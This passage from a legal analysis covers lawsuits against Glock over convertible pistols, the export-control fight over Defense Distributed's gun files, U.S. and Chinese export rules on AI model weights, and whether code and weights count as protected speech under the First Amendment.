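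The comparison with cars does not help Glock as much as its lawyers suggest. A thief is responsible for stealing a car, but that does not settle whether the manufacturer should have fitted an inexpensive anti-theft device. Glock has a better argument about notice, because a company can know about switches without knowing that its pistol design is illegal. PLCAA's exception for defective guns is of little use when the shooter committed a crime, so Chicago relies on the predicate exception and on an Illinois consumer fraud law that the legislature amended in 2023 to cover gun companies. In Glock's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion for Certification of Issues* (2025), the company argued that a "knowing" violation requires knowing that one's conduct is illegal, and that nothing in the Illinois law suggested that a decades-old pistol design had become illegal.

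### The rulings so far

Glock's defenses have mostly not persuaded trial judges. In August 2025 a Minnesota judge refused to dismiss that state's suit. *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that the judge held that PLCAA did not bar the claims and that the state had adequately alleged that illegal conversions were "foreseeable and known" to the company.

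Judge Allen Walker reached a similar result in Chicago on September 18. He held that the amended Illinois law fits the predicate exception and that the city could pursue its claims despite the Illinois Supreme Court's 2004 ruling on duty and proximate cause. On October 14, a New Jersey judge let that state's suit continue, as Blackburn (2025) reported in *N.J. lawsuit against Glock to continue after judge strikes down effort*. Philadelphia filed its own suit in March 2026.

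All three judges ruled before trial and took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. None decided that Glock's design was unreasonable or that a different design would have prevented any particular shooting.

Glock asked for permission to appeal the Chicago ruling before trial. It argued that PLCAA protects companies from having to defend a suit at all, so an appeal after trial would come too late. Walker refused in January 2026. Later that month, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a lower appeals court to hear an early appeal by Smith & Wesson in a different case, and Glock asked Walker to reconsider. He denied that request in April in Cook County Circuit Court's *Order Denying Reconsideration* (2026). He agreed that the two cases shared a question about the predicate exception but thought that answering it would not resolve every claim against every defendant. He also refused to pause discovery,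 so Glock might have to hand over internal documents about switches and possible redesigns.

### Why Glock changed its pistols

California tried to address convertible pistols through legislation. According to Giffords, the state's 2022 law on gun companies' duties presumes that a product is abnormally dangerous if its design or marketing foreseeably promotes illegal conversion, but enforcing that rule still requires a lawsuit. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more direct measure that bars licensed dealers from selling readily convertible pistols starting July 1, 2026. The ban covers most of the Glocks on the market at the time of signing.

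Later that October, Glock announced that it would discontinue most of its commercial models and introduce a new line, the V series. Gun writers and dealers saw the new models as an attempt to make conversion harder. Glock said it was simplifying its product range and did not credit the lawsuits or California's law. A company would have good reason to avoid saying that it had changed a design because of a pending suit.

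It is reasonable to give litigation some of the credit. Switches for Glocks had existed since at least 1987, and the company had kept the same basic design throughout. It announced the change after three judges in about two months had refused to dismiss suits demanding something very similar. The rulings also weakened Glock's argument about notice, because it would be harder to say it did not know if it kept selling the pistol after a judge had held that a statute could apply to the design.

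But California's law explains the redesign at least as well. It threatened to shut Glock's main products out of the most populous state on a fixed date, whether or not any plaintiff won. The order of events in October does not show which pressure caused the change, because a manufacturer cannot redesign a range of pistols in a few weeks. Glock must have begun earlier, while the suits were pending and the California bill was moving through the legislature. The two pressures may also have reinforced each other, since the suits drew attention to the problem the bill addressed.

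On the public evidence, litigation probably contributed to Glock's redesign, but nobody can say whether the company would have made the same change without it. Discovery could clarify this if it produces records of when engineers began the redesign and what their managers told them. It will take longer to learn whether the redesign reduces crime, because it does not alter the Glocks people already own. By Webster's figures, the average crime gun recovered in Pennsylvania was first sold about seven years earlier.

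## How export controls were used to stop publication of gun files

Tort suits against gun companies usually come after someone has fired a gun. When Defense Distributed began publishing files for making guns at home, federal officials tried to stop the publication itself, using a law that Congress had written to regulate the arms trade.

### How posting a file can be an export

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president decides which military goods need an export license. The State Department keeps the list of these goods, called the Munitions List, and issues the licenses. In 2013 the list covered ordinary pistols and rifles, as well as "technical data" about them, such as blueprints, plans and manufacturing instructions.

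The department's regulations defined exporting technical data to include disclosing it to a foreign person, "whether in the United States or abroad". An engineer in Ohio who showed a controlled rifle blueprint to a visiting German colleague was therefore exporting it. The department reasoned that posting the blueprint on an open website was also an export, because foreigners could download it. This applied even if the person posting it charged nothing and did not know who was reading it.

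An exception covered information in the "public domain", which included material available in bookstores and public libraries. Without this exception, a librarian might have needed a license to lend a gunsmithing manual to a foreign student. But the department read the exception as covering only information that was already public, so anyone who wanted to publish new technical data had to get approval first.

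### The letter of May 2013

Defense Distributed had been posting files since 2012 without asking for approval. On May 8, 2013, days after the company released the design for the Liberator pistol, the State Department sent a letter asking it to take the files down (Judge Davis, 2016, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*). The department wrote that the company "may have released" controlled data without permission and had to remove the files while the department determined which ones were subject to export controls.

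The company complied. Violations could bring fines of more than a million dollars and, if deliberate, up to twenty years in prison. Yet in nearly forty years of these controls, the department had never tried to enforce them against anyone for posting files online.

The department was supposed to classify the files within 45 days but took nearly two years. It then found that its rules covered only some of the files, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). The company needed a license to post the covered files. The department could refuse a license whenever it thought refusal "advisable", and its regulations barred courts from reviewing the decision.

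Officials thus kept a publisher silent for years without first having to persuade a judge. They had much less success stopping the spread of the Liberator files, which people had already downloaded hundreds of thousands of times and which sites such as The Pirate Bay continued to offer.

### The Fifth Circuit's comparison of harms

In May 2015, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department in federal court in Texas. They argued that the approval requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the requirement during the case.

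To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable injury before the case is decided, that this injury outweighs the harm the injunction would do to the other side, and that the injunction would not damage the public interest. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015), the trial judge found that the plaintiffs had shown only irreparable injury and refused the injunction.

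The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, affirmed this decision by two votes to one in September 2016. Davis wrote for the majority that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its constitutional rights only until it won the case, whereas wrongly granting it would let the company post new files before losing, and foreign websites would keep them available "essentially forever". Because the second harm would be permanent, the majority ruled for the government without deciding who was right about the law.

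The company objected that the Liberator files were already widely available. Davis replied that it also planned to release many new files. These included instructions for making the metal receiver of an AR-15 rifle on the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that the company sold. The department restricted the export of those instructions, but not of the machine or its manual.

Almost anything published online is just as permanent, so Davis's argument favors the government at this stage whenever the government can point to a serious enough danger. The "temporary" harm was also long, since the company had already waited more than three years for permission. A developer who asked a court to suspend a licensing rule for model weights would face the same comparison of harms, and would probably have a weaker case if the model could do more damage than a plastic pistol.

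### The dissent

Judge Jones thought the majority had avoided the main question. In her view, "export" plainly means sending goods to another country for trade, which does not include giving information away on a domestic website. She also found it absurd that the department treated newspapers and libraries as part of the public domain but excluded the internet, since foreigners can read American newspapers and visit American libraries too.

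Jones accepted that the government could prosecute people who sent weapons technology to foreign powers, but she worried about how many other people the rule might cover. A hobbyist who explained on a blog how to build a rifle would be disclosing technical data to any foreigner who read it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say definitely whether the department would regulate such posts. She thought the requirement was probably an unconstitutional prior restraint.

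She also doubted that the restriction did much for national security, since designs for six- and eight-shot printed handguns were already online. Davis answered that the world was "not yet awash" with the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no skill. He added that the company could lawfully share its files with Americans if it could keep them from everyone else, which it could not do on an open website.

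Judge Davis recorded in March 2017 that the full court had voted not to rehear *Defense Distributed v. United States*. The dissenting judges complained that the company had been "effectively muzzled for over three years". The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) urged the Supreme Court not to take the case and cited plans to rewrite the rules on firearms exports. The justices declined to hear the appeal in January 2018.

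### The settlement and the states' suit

That spring the government was still defending its position in the Texas trial court, but it completed a settlement with the plaintiffs in June 2018. The State Department agreed to approve the disputed files for unlimited release by July 27 and to suspend its controls on them while it wrote a permanent rule taking them off the Munitions List. It also paid the plaintiffs about $40,000.

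The government had been planning for some time to move ordinary firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's less strict one. That plan explains why it might drop the case, but not why it approved the files before the new rule was ready.

Defense Distributed put gun files back online on July 27. Three days later, eight states and the District of Columbia sued the State Department in Seattle, and more states joined later. Judge Robert Lasnik suspended the department's approval the day after the suit was filed and ruled it unlawful in November 2019.

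Lasnik relied on administrative law, which allows a federal agency to change its policy only if it gives reasons and follows the procedures Congress has set. The State Department had to notify Congress 30 days before removing an item from the Munitions List, and it had not done so. It also had not explained why files it had treated as a danger to national security for five years had stopped being one. The ruling therefore left the department free to try again with proper notice and a better explanation.

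Restoring the export controls did not ban the files inside the United States. Lasnik pointed out in August 2018 that the company could still mail or email them to Americans, and it promptly began selling them that way. Export controls do little to stop someone in New Jersey from buying the files and printing a gun at home, which helps explain why the state passed its own criminal law that year.

### The Commerce Department's rule on files ready to print

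In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments published two rules to transfer export control of most ordinary firearms, and the files for making them, from State to Commerce. Commerce's regulations normally do not apply to published information, which includes anything posted on the internet for anyone to read. A simple transfer would therefore have ended export controls on gun files posted online.

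Commerce therefore wrote an exception, 15 C.F.R. 734.7(c), in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). It keeps a file under control even after someone posts it online if the file meets two conditions:

- It is for producing a complete firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver.
- It is in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

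Commerce requires a license to send such a file to nearly every country, so posting it openly requires one too. The exception does not cover a printed book of gun drawings or a file for making only a magazine. The State Department's old rule was much broader because it could also cover drawings and written instructions.

The rule's reach depends on what "ready" means. People usually share 3D-printing designs as files that describe an object's shape. The user then runs the file through a slicer, an often free program that converts the shape into G-code, the step-by-step instructions for the machine's movements. If only G-code counts as ready, a publisher can avoid the rule by leaving that conversion to the user, who can do it in a few minutes. The regulation's examples support a broader reading because they include AMF, a format that describes a shape and still needs slicing.

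The states still objected, telling the Ninth Circuit that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files. Everytown, a gun-control group, quotes this line with approval in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*. Commerce has since revised its firearms controls more than once, most recently in a July 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026).

### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted the second injunction

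This time 22 states and the District of Columbia sued. On March 6, 2020, days before the transfer was due to take effect, another Seattle judge blocked the part that concerned files for 3D-printing guns. The rest of the transfer went ahead (Halliday and Hanna, 2020). As a result, for more than a year the Commerce Department controlled exports of ordinary pistols while the State Department still controlled the files for printing guns.

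A divided Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction on April 27, 2021, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. Judge Nelson, writing for the majority, found that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer. He did not find that the transfer was wise or that the agencies had explained it well. Judge Whaley dissented.

Midpage's case summary, *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), quotes the two provisions that blocked the states' challenge. One, added in 1989, states that the "designation" of items as defense articles "shall not be subject to judicial review". The other exempts Commerce's export-control functions from several parts of the main statute used to challenge federal agencies. Because the states could not get either rule reviewed, they were unlikely to win and so could not get a preliminary injunction.

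The first provision is harder to apply because it mentions designating items, and the states were challenging the removal of some. The majority treated both as exercises of the same power, which is reasonable but not the only possible reading. The result at least treats the two sides alike, since the provision that had made it hard for Defense Distributed to challenge the listing of its files now kept the states from challenging their removal.

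The injunction stayed in force until May 26, 2021, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). Control over the files then passed to the Commerce Department, as Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021) explains.

### What the federal courts never decided

In 2016 Davis listed the difficult questions his court was leaving for later: whether posting a file for unrestricted download was an export, whether the files were protected speech and, if so, how strictly judges should examine the rules, and whether the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

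The export cases never answered any of these questions. The Texas trial judge thought the company would probably lose, but the Fifth Circuit refused to take a position, and the parties settled before a final ruling. The Seattle cases were about notice, explanation and courts' power to review agencies. The Third Circuit's 2026 decision in the New Jersey case deals with part of the speech question, but under a different law.

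These cases do not settle whether the government may require a license before someone publishes a dangerous file. They do show that an agency can delay publication while the question stays open, because the threat of prosecution and the slow pace of litigation kept one publisher's files off its website for about five years.

### Export controls on model weights

Commerce took a different approach when it first wrote export controls for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most powerful models. The controls on weights applied only to unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

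Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two exemptions. One covered all published weights, however powerful the model. The other covered the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if the closed model was over the threshold. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being.

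The rule never had much practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, Congress's audit agency, GAO, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have told Congress about its decision not to enforce the rule.

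Commerce finally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This deleted the special export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule focuses on computing power instead. Among other things, it requires licenses for advanced chips bound for overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

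The United States therefore has no export control written specifically for model weights, open or closed. General export rules still apply to unpublished weights, for example if a company sends them to an embargoed country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that Commerce has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. It has not usually treated letting foreigners use software on an American server as an export if they cannot download it.

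Commerce can also act against a single company. In June 2026 it restricted exports of two closed Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce lifted them on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). As with the 2013 letter, officials acted first and left the legal arguments for later. The episode did not test whether Commerce could use a similar order to stop a developer from publishing weights.

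### China's draft

China may also treat open releases more leniently. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but does not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

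The exemption protects someone who shares a model that is already public, but if a developer needs even a simplified license for a new model, the government can still stop its first release. The State Department took a similar position in 2013, when it accepted that public information could circulate freely but insisted on approving anything new. How much the Chinese version restrains developers will depend on the final list and on how readily officials grant the licenses.

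### The incentive to publish

If Commerce had enforced the diffusion rule, an American company with a closed model powerful enough to be covered would have needed a license to install the weights under guard in a Brazilian bank's data center, where it could limit access to them. The company could have posted the same weights online without a license, even though nobody could undo that release and it would have made them available to everyone, including the governments that the rule aimed to keep them from.

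The second exemption extended this effect to competitors. Once a developer published a model, closed models weaker than it were also exempt. A Chinese company could therefore have exempted American weights from American export rules by publishing a stronger model. This made some sense, since guarding a secret model is of little use when anyone can download a better one. But it let the developer most willing to publish determine which closed models remained subject to export controls.

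People usually defend exempting published technology by arguing that controlling it would be futile and would mostly burden honest researchers. This argument is convincing for weights already in circulation, but much less so for weights being published for the first time.

A company will rarely give away an expensive model just to avoid applying for a license. The exemption matters more to developers who already have reasons to publish, such as companies that sell computing services or are trying to win users from better-known rivals. Commerce never enforced the diffusion rule, so there is no record of anyone publishing weights to avoid it.

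The 2020 gun-file rule shows that an agency can close this gap by continuing to control published material that is ready to use. Weights are arguably closer to a printer-ready file than to a blueprint, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them almost at once. But a similar rule for weights would require a license before publication. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

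Without a rule of that kind, export controls have to work on something other than the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because a copied model still needs chips to run, and large-scale use takes a great many. Restricting access to chips is a weaker barrier against someone who needs to run the model only a few times.

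## Whether gun files and model weights are protected speech

A law against publishing gun files or model weights raises a First Amendment problem only if publishing them counts as speech in the constitutional sense. Judges have to settle this question, known as coverage, before they ask whether the First Amendment protects the speech from a particular restriction. In an example the Third Circuit took from the law professor Orin Kerr, robbing a bank may teach people how to rob one, but the First Amendment does not cover robbery, so a robber cannot use it to demand that the state justify its law. The First Amendment does cover a political march, so a city needs a good reason to keep marchers off a street, though it may well have one.

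In practice, whether the First Amendment covers something often decides the case. The government has to defend a law that restricts speech with reasons and usually with evidence, whereas almost any sensible purpose is enough to justify a law that restricts something else.

The older cases about software also depend on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other trained people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can run.

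### Three cases behind a slogan

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. Federal officials controlled the export of encryption software because foreign governments and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to publish his academic paper, his source code, and a plain-English version of the code's instructions. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

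The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. Bernstein had filed statements from cryptographers and programmers saying so, and the government had offered nothing to contradict them. The code he submitted could not encrypt a message because he had left out a central component. The government argued that source code differed from a recipe because it could control a computer. Fletcher rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" was enough to remove First Amendment protection. But she wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she took no position on object code.

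The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case with more judges, and the dispute ended before they ruled. Other courts still cite Fletcher's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy might need a license. Chief Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In his view, what the code can do matters when a court later weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. He sent the case back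 without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered DeCSS, a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley had posted it online, and film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. The court accepted that both source code and object code can be speech, since experienced programmers can read either. But it upheld an order forbidding him to post the program, because the law targeted what DeCSS did to a DVD, not what it might teach a reader. The court compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, which would not restrict speech just because some of the keys had slogans on them.

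Corley argued that a program is like a blueprint or a recipe. The judges replied that a blueprint produces nothing until someone understands it, makes decisions and acts, whereas a program may need only a click. They also relied on an earlier case about software that told currency traders when to buy and sell. They read that case to mean that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, though the same code may be speech when one programmer shows it to another.

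Software developers and civil liberties groups often sum up these cases as "code is speech", which overstates what the courts decided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, used the slogan again in June 2026 when it criticized the export controls on two Anthropic models. Bernstein won an opinion that the court later withdrew, Junger won another hearing, and Corley lost. Only the *Junger* court treated all source code as covered by the First Amendment, and none of the three courts held that people may publish a program regardless of what it does.

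### The Third Circuit's new test

Defense Distributed relied on these cases when it challenged New Jersey's 2018 law against distributing printable gun files. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but it refused to presume coverage because the Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas.

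Judge Krause rejected the comparison between code and musical scores. A score has no purely functional use, because playing music is always expressive, but a program can run a washing machine without expressing anything. She found aeronautical charts a closer comparison. They convey information, but courts have treated them as products, more like a compass than a book, because pilots simply rely on them.

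The opinion lists five considerations for deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

- its technical nature, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

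Krause did not rank these considerations, and she did not apply them to the gun files because the complaint described the files in too little detail. It listed many formats without explaining which ones a printer could use. It also mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator pistol, which could have meant a history of the gun, something New Jersey does not restrict. The company had asserted that every file expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but the judges treated this as a conclusion without supporting facts. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add detail, but the company, which had argued that all code is speech, declined and so lost the case for good.

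Supporters of either side could find something to like in the Third Circuit's ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* makes New Jersey's case in its title, but overstates the ruling. The court held only that this complaint had not shown a First Amendment problem, not that New Jersey may ban these files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) took the ruling to improve technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough. That reading is fair, if limited, because the Third Circuit had never before held that the First Amendment can cover code.

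A better complaint might have produced different answers for different files. A text file explaining federal gun law is plainly speech. A computer-aided design file is harder to classify, because an engineer can use it to examine how the pistol's parts fit together and change them, but it is also most of what a hobbyist needs to print the gun. G-code, which a printer follows directly, is closest to object code and has the weakest claim to protection. Krause acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into either traditional category of code.

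### The petition to the Supreme Court

The company's lawyers object mainly to the order in which the Third Circuit considers the issues. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that a program's function should matter only when a court decides whether the government may restrict it, as in *Junger*. They compare code to threats and incitement, which can also do harm. The Supreme Court asks when the government may punish threats, they argue, rather than ending the case by declaring that threats are not speech. They also point out that the Court has extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games as each came along.

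They object that, in practice, publishers of unfamiliar technology must now put expert-level detail into the first document they file, before either side has gathered evidence. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) similarly calls the test a "new obstacle". Blackman and Flores report that two weeks after the ruling, in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the test's five considerations and refused a temporary order because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts to apply them.

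The objection about the order of questions has some merit, because a judge who decides at the outset that code is purely functional never requires the state to show that its ban will do any good. The pleading objection is less persuasive in this case, because the company that published the files knew as much about them as anyone and declined an invitation to describe them. The comparison with threats assumes that code, like a threat, is addressed to a person who understands it, which is the point in dispute. The petition's phrase "communicative computer code" likewise assumes that the code communicates something, which the company had failed to show.

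The petition describes a direct conflict between the Third and Sixth Circuits, and the two courts did announce different rules. But the facts also differed. In the Sixth Circuit case, Junger had written readable source code, and the government accepted that such code could convey ideas, whereas the Third Circuit could not tell what many of the files were. The justices may prefer to wait for a case with a fuller record. The petition also asks the justices to decide whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas, and a ruling on that point alone could move the case without settling anything about speech.

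New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but on September 24 the Court asked it for a response, which suggests that at least one justice wanted to hear more. As of early December, the latest entry on the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) was the state's opposition, filed on November 25. If the justices decline to hear the case, the five considerations will remain in force in the Third Circuit, and judges elsewhere may borrow them as the one in Florida did.

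### Applying the five considerations to weights

Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a large language model, the code for running it, and a paper on how it works. A state forbids publishing the weights without a license, and the company sues in New Jersey.

The technical nature of weights counts against the company. They are neither source code nor object code, and no programmer wrote them. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes a typical model as a multi-gigabyte list of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot understand by reading, only by running the model or subjecting it to sophisticated analysis. The company could reply that weights are data and contain no instructions, since a separate program does arithmetic with them. This is true but may not help much, because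 the same short program can often run many different models, so most of what distinguishes their abilities is in the weights.

The way people use weights also weakens the company's case, though to a lesser extent. Most people who download them want to run the model. Some researchers study weights to find out how a model represents what it has learned, and the company could file statements from them, as Bernstein did from cryptographers. But a judge might find such uses too rare. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting in *Bernstein*, took this view of encryption code because the overwhelming majority of people wanted to protect their messages and had no interest in discussing how the code worked.

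Next, the judge would consider who is communicating with whom. When a user runs a model, the weights go into a computer, which is not speech under the Second Circuit's approach. The user reads the model's replies, but the company did not write them and cannot know in advance what they will be. The company's best argument on this point is that it also publishes for other developers, who do learn from its work, though mostly by reverse-engineering it as they would a competitor's product.

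The company's strongest argument is about what the weights are for. A language model produces sentences, so its function is harder to separate from expression than a printed pistol's. Rozenshtein partly agrees. He thinks the object code of a video game is not itself speech, but that the government still could not ban the game's sale. Likewise, he thinks a limit on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models. He responds that most people use models on a company's servers and do not need the weights. This is a poor answer for a journalist who cannot risk sending notes about a source to another company, though it is a good one for everyday uses. The company also has a much weaker claim to an expressive purpose if its model is built to predict how proteins fold or to find flaws in software.

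The most disputed question is what weights communicate. Nobody can read a statement in them. But a model trained only on one party's newspapers will answer political questions differently from one trained only on the other's, so the weights in some sense carry a point of view.

A court applying the test today would probably find that the First Amendment does not cover most models' weights. That result is far from certain for a general-purpose language model, because the Third Circuit did not explain what to do when the considerations conflict. A company that described its model and its users in detail might at least avoid the early dismissal that ended Defense Distributed's case.

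Under this test, a judge who cares most about whether people can read the code will favor the gun publisher, because a person can understand a gun design by looking at it, while weights are unreadable. A judge who cares most about what the code produces will favor the AI developer, because much of a language model's output is text for people to read, while the thing a gun file makes is not expressive.

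### The code and the paper

The company has a much better claim for the code it releases with the weights. The programs for training and running models are usually source code. Other engineers read them, borrow techniques from them and suggest corrections, so the code communicates methods to people as well as instructing a machine. Every court discussed here would probably find that the First Amendment covers such code, although a program released only in compiled form would be harder to defend.

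The paper is the easiest case for speech protection because it consists of prose, equations and graphs, is written to explain something to other people, and is not executed by a machine. In Bernstein's case, the State Department eventually gave up its claim to control his paper.

A legislature could therefore restrict only the weights. The law would be easier to defend because the company could still publish its findings. It would also keep much of its effect, since few readers of a paper could afford to train a similar model.

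### Are weights a machine or an anthology?

Rozenshtein's argument, published two years before the Third Circuit ruled, closely resembles the court's reasoning. Both use Kerr's criticism of *Junger* that everything is a good way of conveying information about itself. Letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but selling padlocks is not speech. Rozenshtein concludes that the First Amendment covers code only when people use it much as they use ordinary language or notation. He puts weights well outside that category because their main use is to make a machine do something.

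He considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which might deserve protection even when nobody can read it, as with the raw output of a DNA sequencer. He replies that people seldom use weights to describe anything. He also allows an exception for someone who publishes weights mainly as a protest, for instance against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest and restricted no more expression than that reason required.

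In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, compares language models to edited collections of other people's writing, because developers choose what text goes into the training data and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of others' speech is itself expressive, even on a massive scale. Paradis concludes that weights made from speech are speech too, and that laws aimed at them should meet the strictest constitutional standard. He limits the argument to language models and says a model trained on Go moves would get only whatever protection scientific data get.

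Paradis thinks it irrelevant that people can't read weights, because they also can't read the pits on a compact disc or the numbers in a digital photograph until a machine decodes them. This is his best point, and it shows that Rozenshtein cannot rely on unreadability alone. But a compact disc plays back the songs somebody put on it, while a language model generates new text in response to whatever the user asks, including text that contradicts what its developer believes. Paradis concedes that models do not reproduce their sources faithfully, but replies that current doctrine does not require them to. That may be so, but his comparison with an anthology is still rather weak, because a developer mainly offers users the ability to produce new works, not a selection of existing ones.

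Another problem is Paradis's separation of data from instructions. He would let the government regulate algorithms more freely than weights, because algorithms usually express only how to do something. But in a modern language model, the algorithm that runs the model is fairly generic, and the knowledge of how to write a computer virus is in the weights. His rule would therefore give the strongest protection to the part of the system that regulators have most reason to worry about.

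Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, side with Rozenshtein. They argue that distributing weights is conduct because weights are mainly functional and not a medium of human communication. They accept that users might still claim a right to receive a model's output. They add that security researchers regard weights as valuable operational assets that thieves may want. This is a reason to guard weights, but it does little to show whether they are speech, since thieves may also want an unpublished novel, which is speech.

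Developers may be able to avoid the argument about readability. Silva (2026), in *Expressive Software Development*, considers the "code as speech" approach outdated because programmers now assemble much of their software from other people's components, often in forms that nobody can read. He treats software development as largely an editorial activity. If judges agree, a developer could claim protection for its choices about how a model behaves. That claim would be strongest against a law restricting which opinions a model may give, and weaker against a law covering every model capable of breaking into a power company's network, regardless of what its designers had chosen to make it say.

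Congress can also protect information by statute. Federal sanctions law exempts "informational materials", partly to preserve the free exchange of ideas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that one company invoked this exemption in a lawsuit over the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department had issued the order under a different statute, which has no such exemption, so the company's argument was difficult to make. A similar exemption in an AI law could protect publishers without a ruling on whether weights are speech.

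### What a court would ask if weights were covered

First Amendment coverage would require the government to justify its law, but would not give developers a right to publish. The burden on the government would depend on whether the law targets the content of speech. A law that banned models for giving unpatriotic answers would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A law aimed at something other than the message would face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and allows the law to restrict not substantially more speech than necessary.

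A ban on models that can break into computers would probably get intermediate scrutiny under the reasoning of *Universal v. Corley*, because such a model does its damage by acting on machines, as DeCSS did. The same model may also be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but a ban based on that ability is harder to classify, because the harm comes from what a person reads and understands, which looks much more like content.

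Intermediate scrutiny can be demanding or fairly mild. Martin, quoting the Supreme Court, wrote that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will directly and materially reduce them. A state would have trouble doing that if an equally capable model were already free to download from a Chinese developer's website. But the Second Circuit upheld the order against Corley even though DeCSS was already widely available and the studios had only indirect evidence that it had led to piracy. The court quoted with approval the trial judge's reasoning that once a program for bypassing security is on the internet, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. It added that Corley had suggested no narrower way to stop the program's instant spread around the world.

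An AI developer could suggest narrower measures, such as offering the weights only to vetted researchers or removing certain material from the training data before release. The state would have to explain why it needed a complete ban if such measures would work, but its case would be stronger if users could easily undo them.

### Licenses and prior restraint

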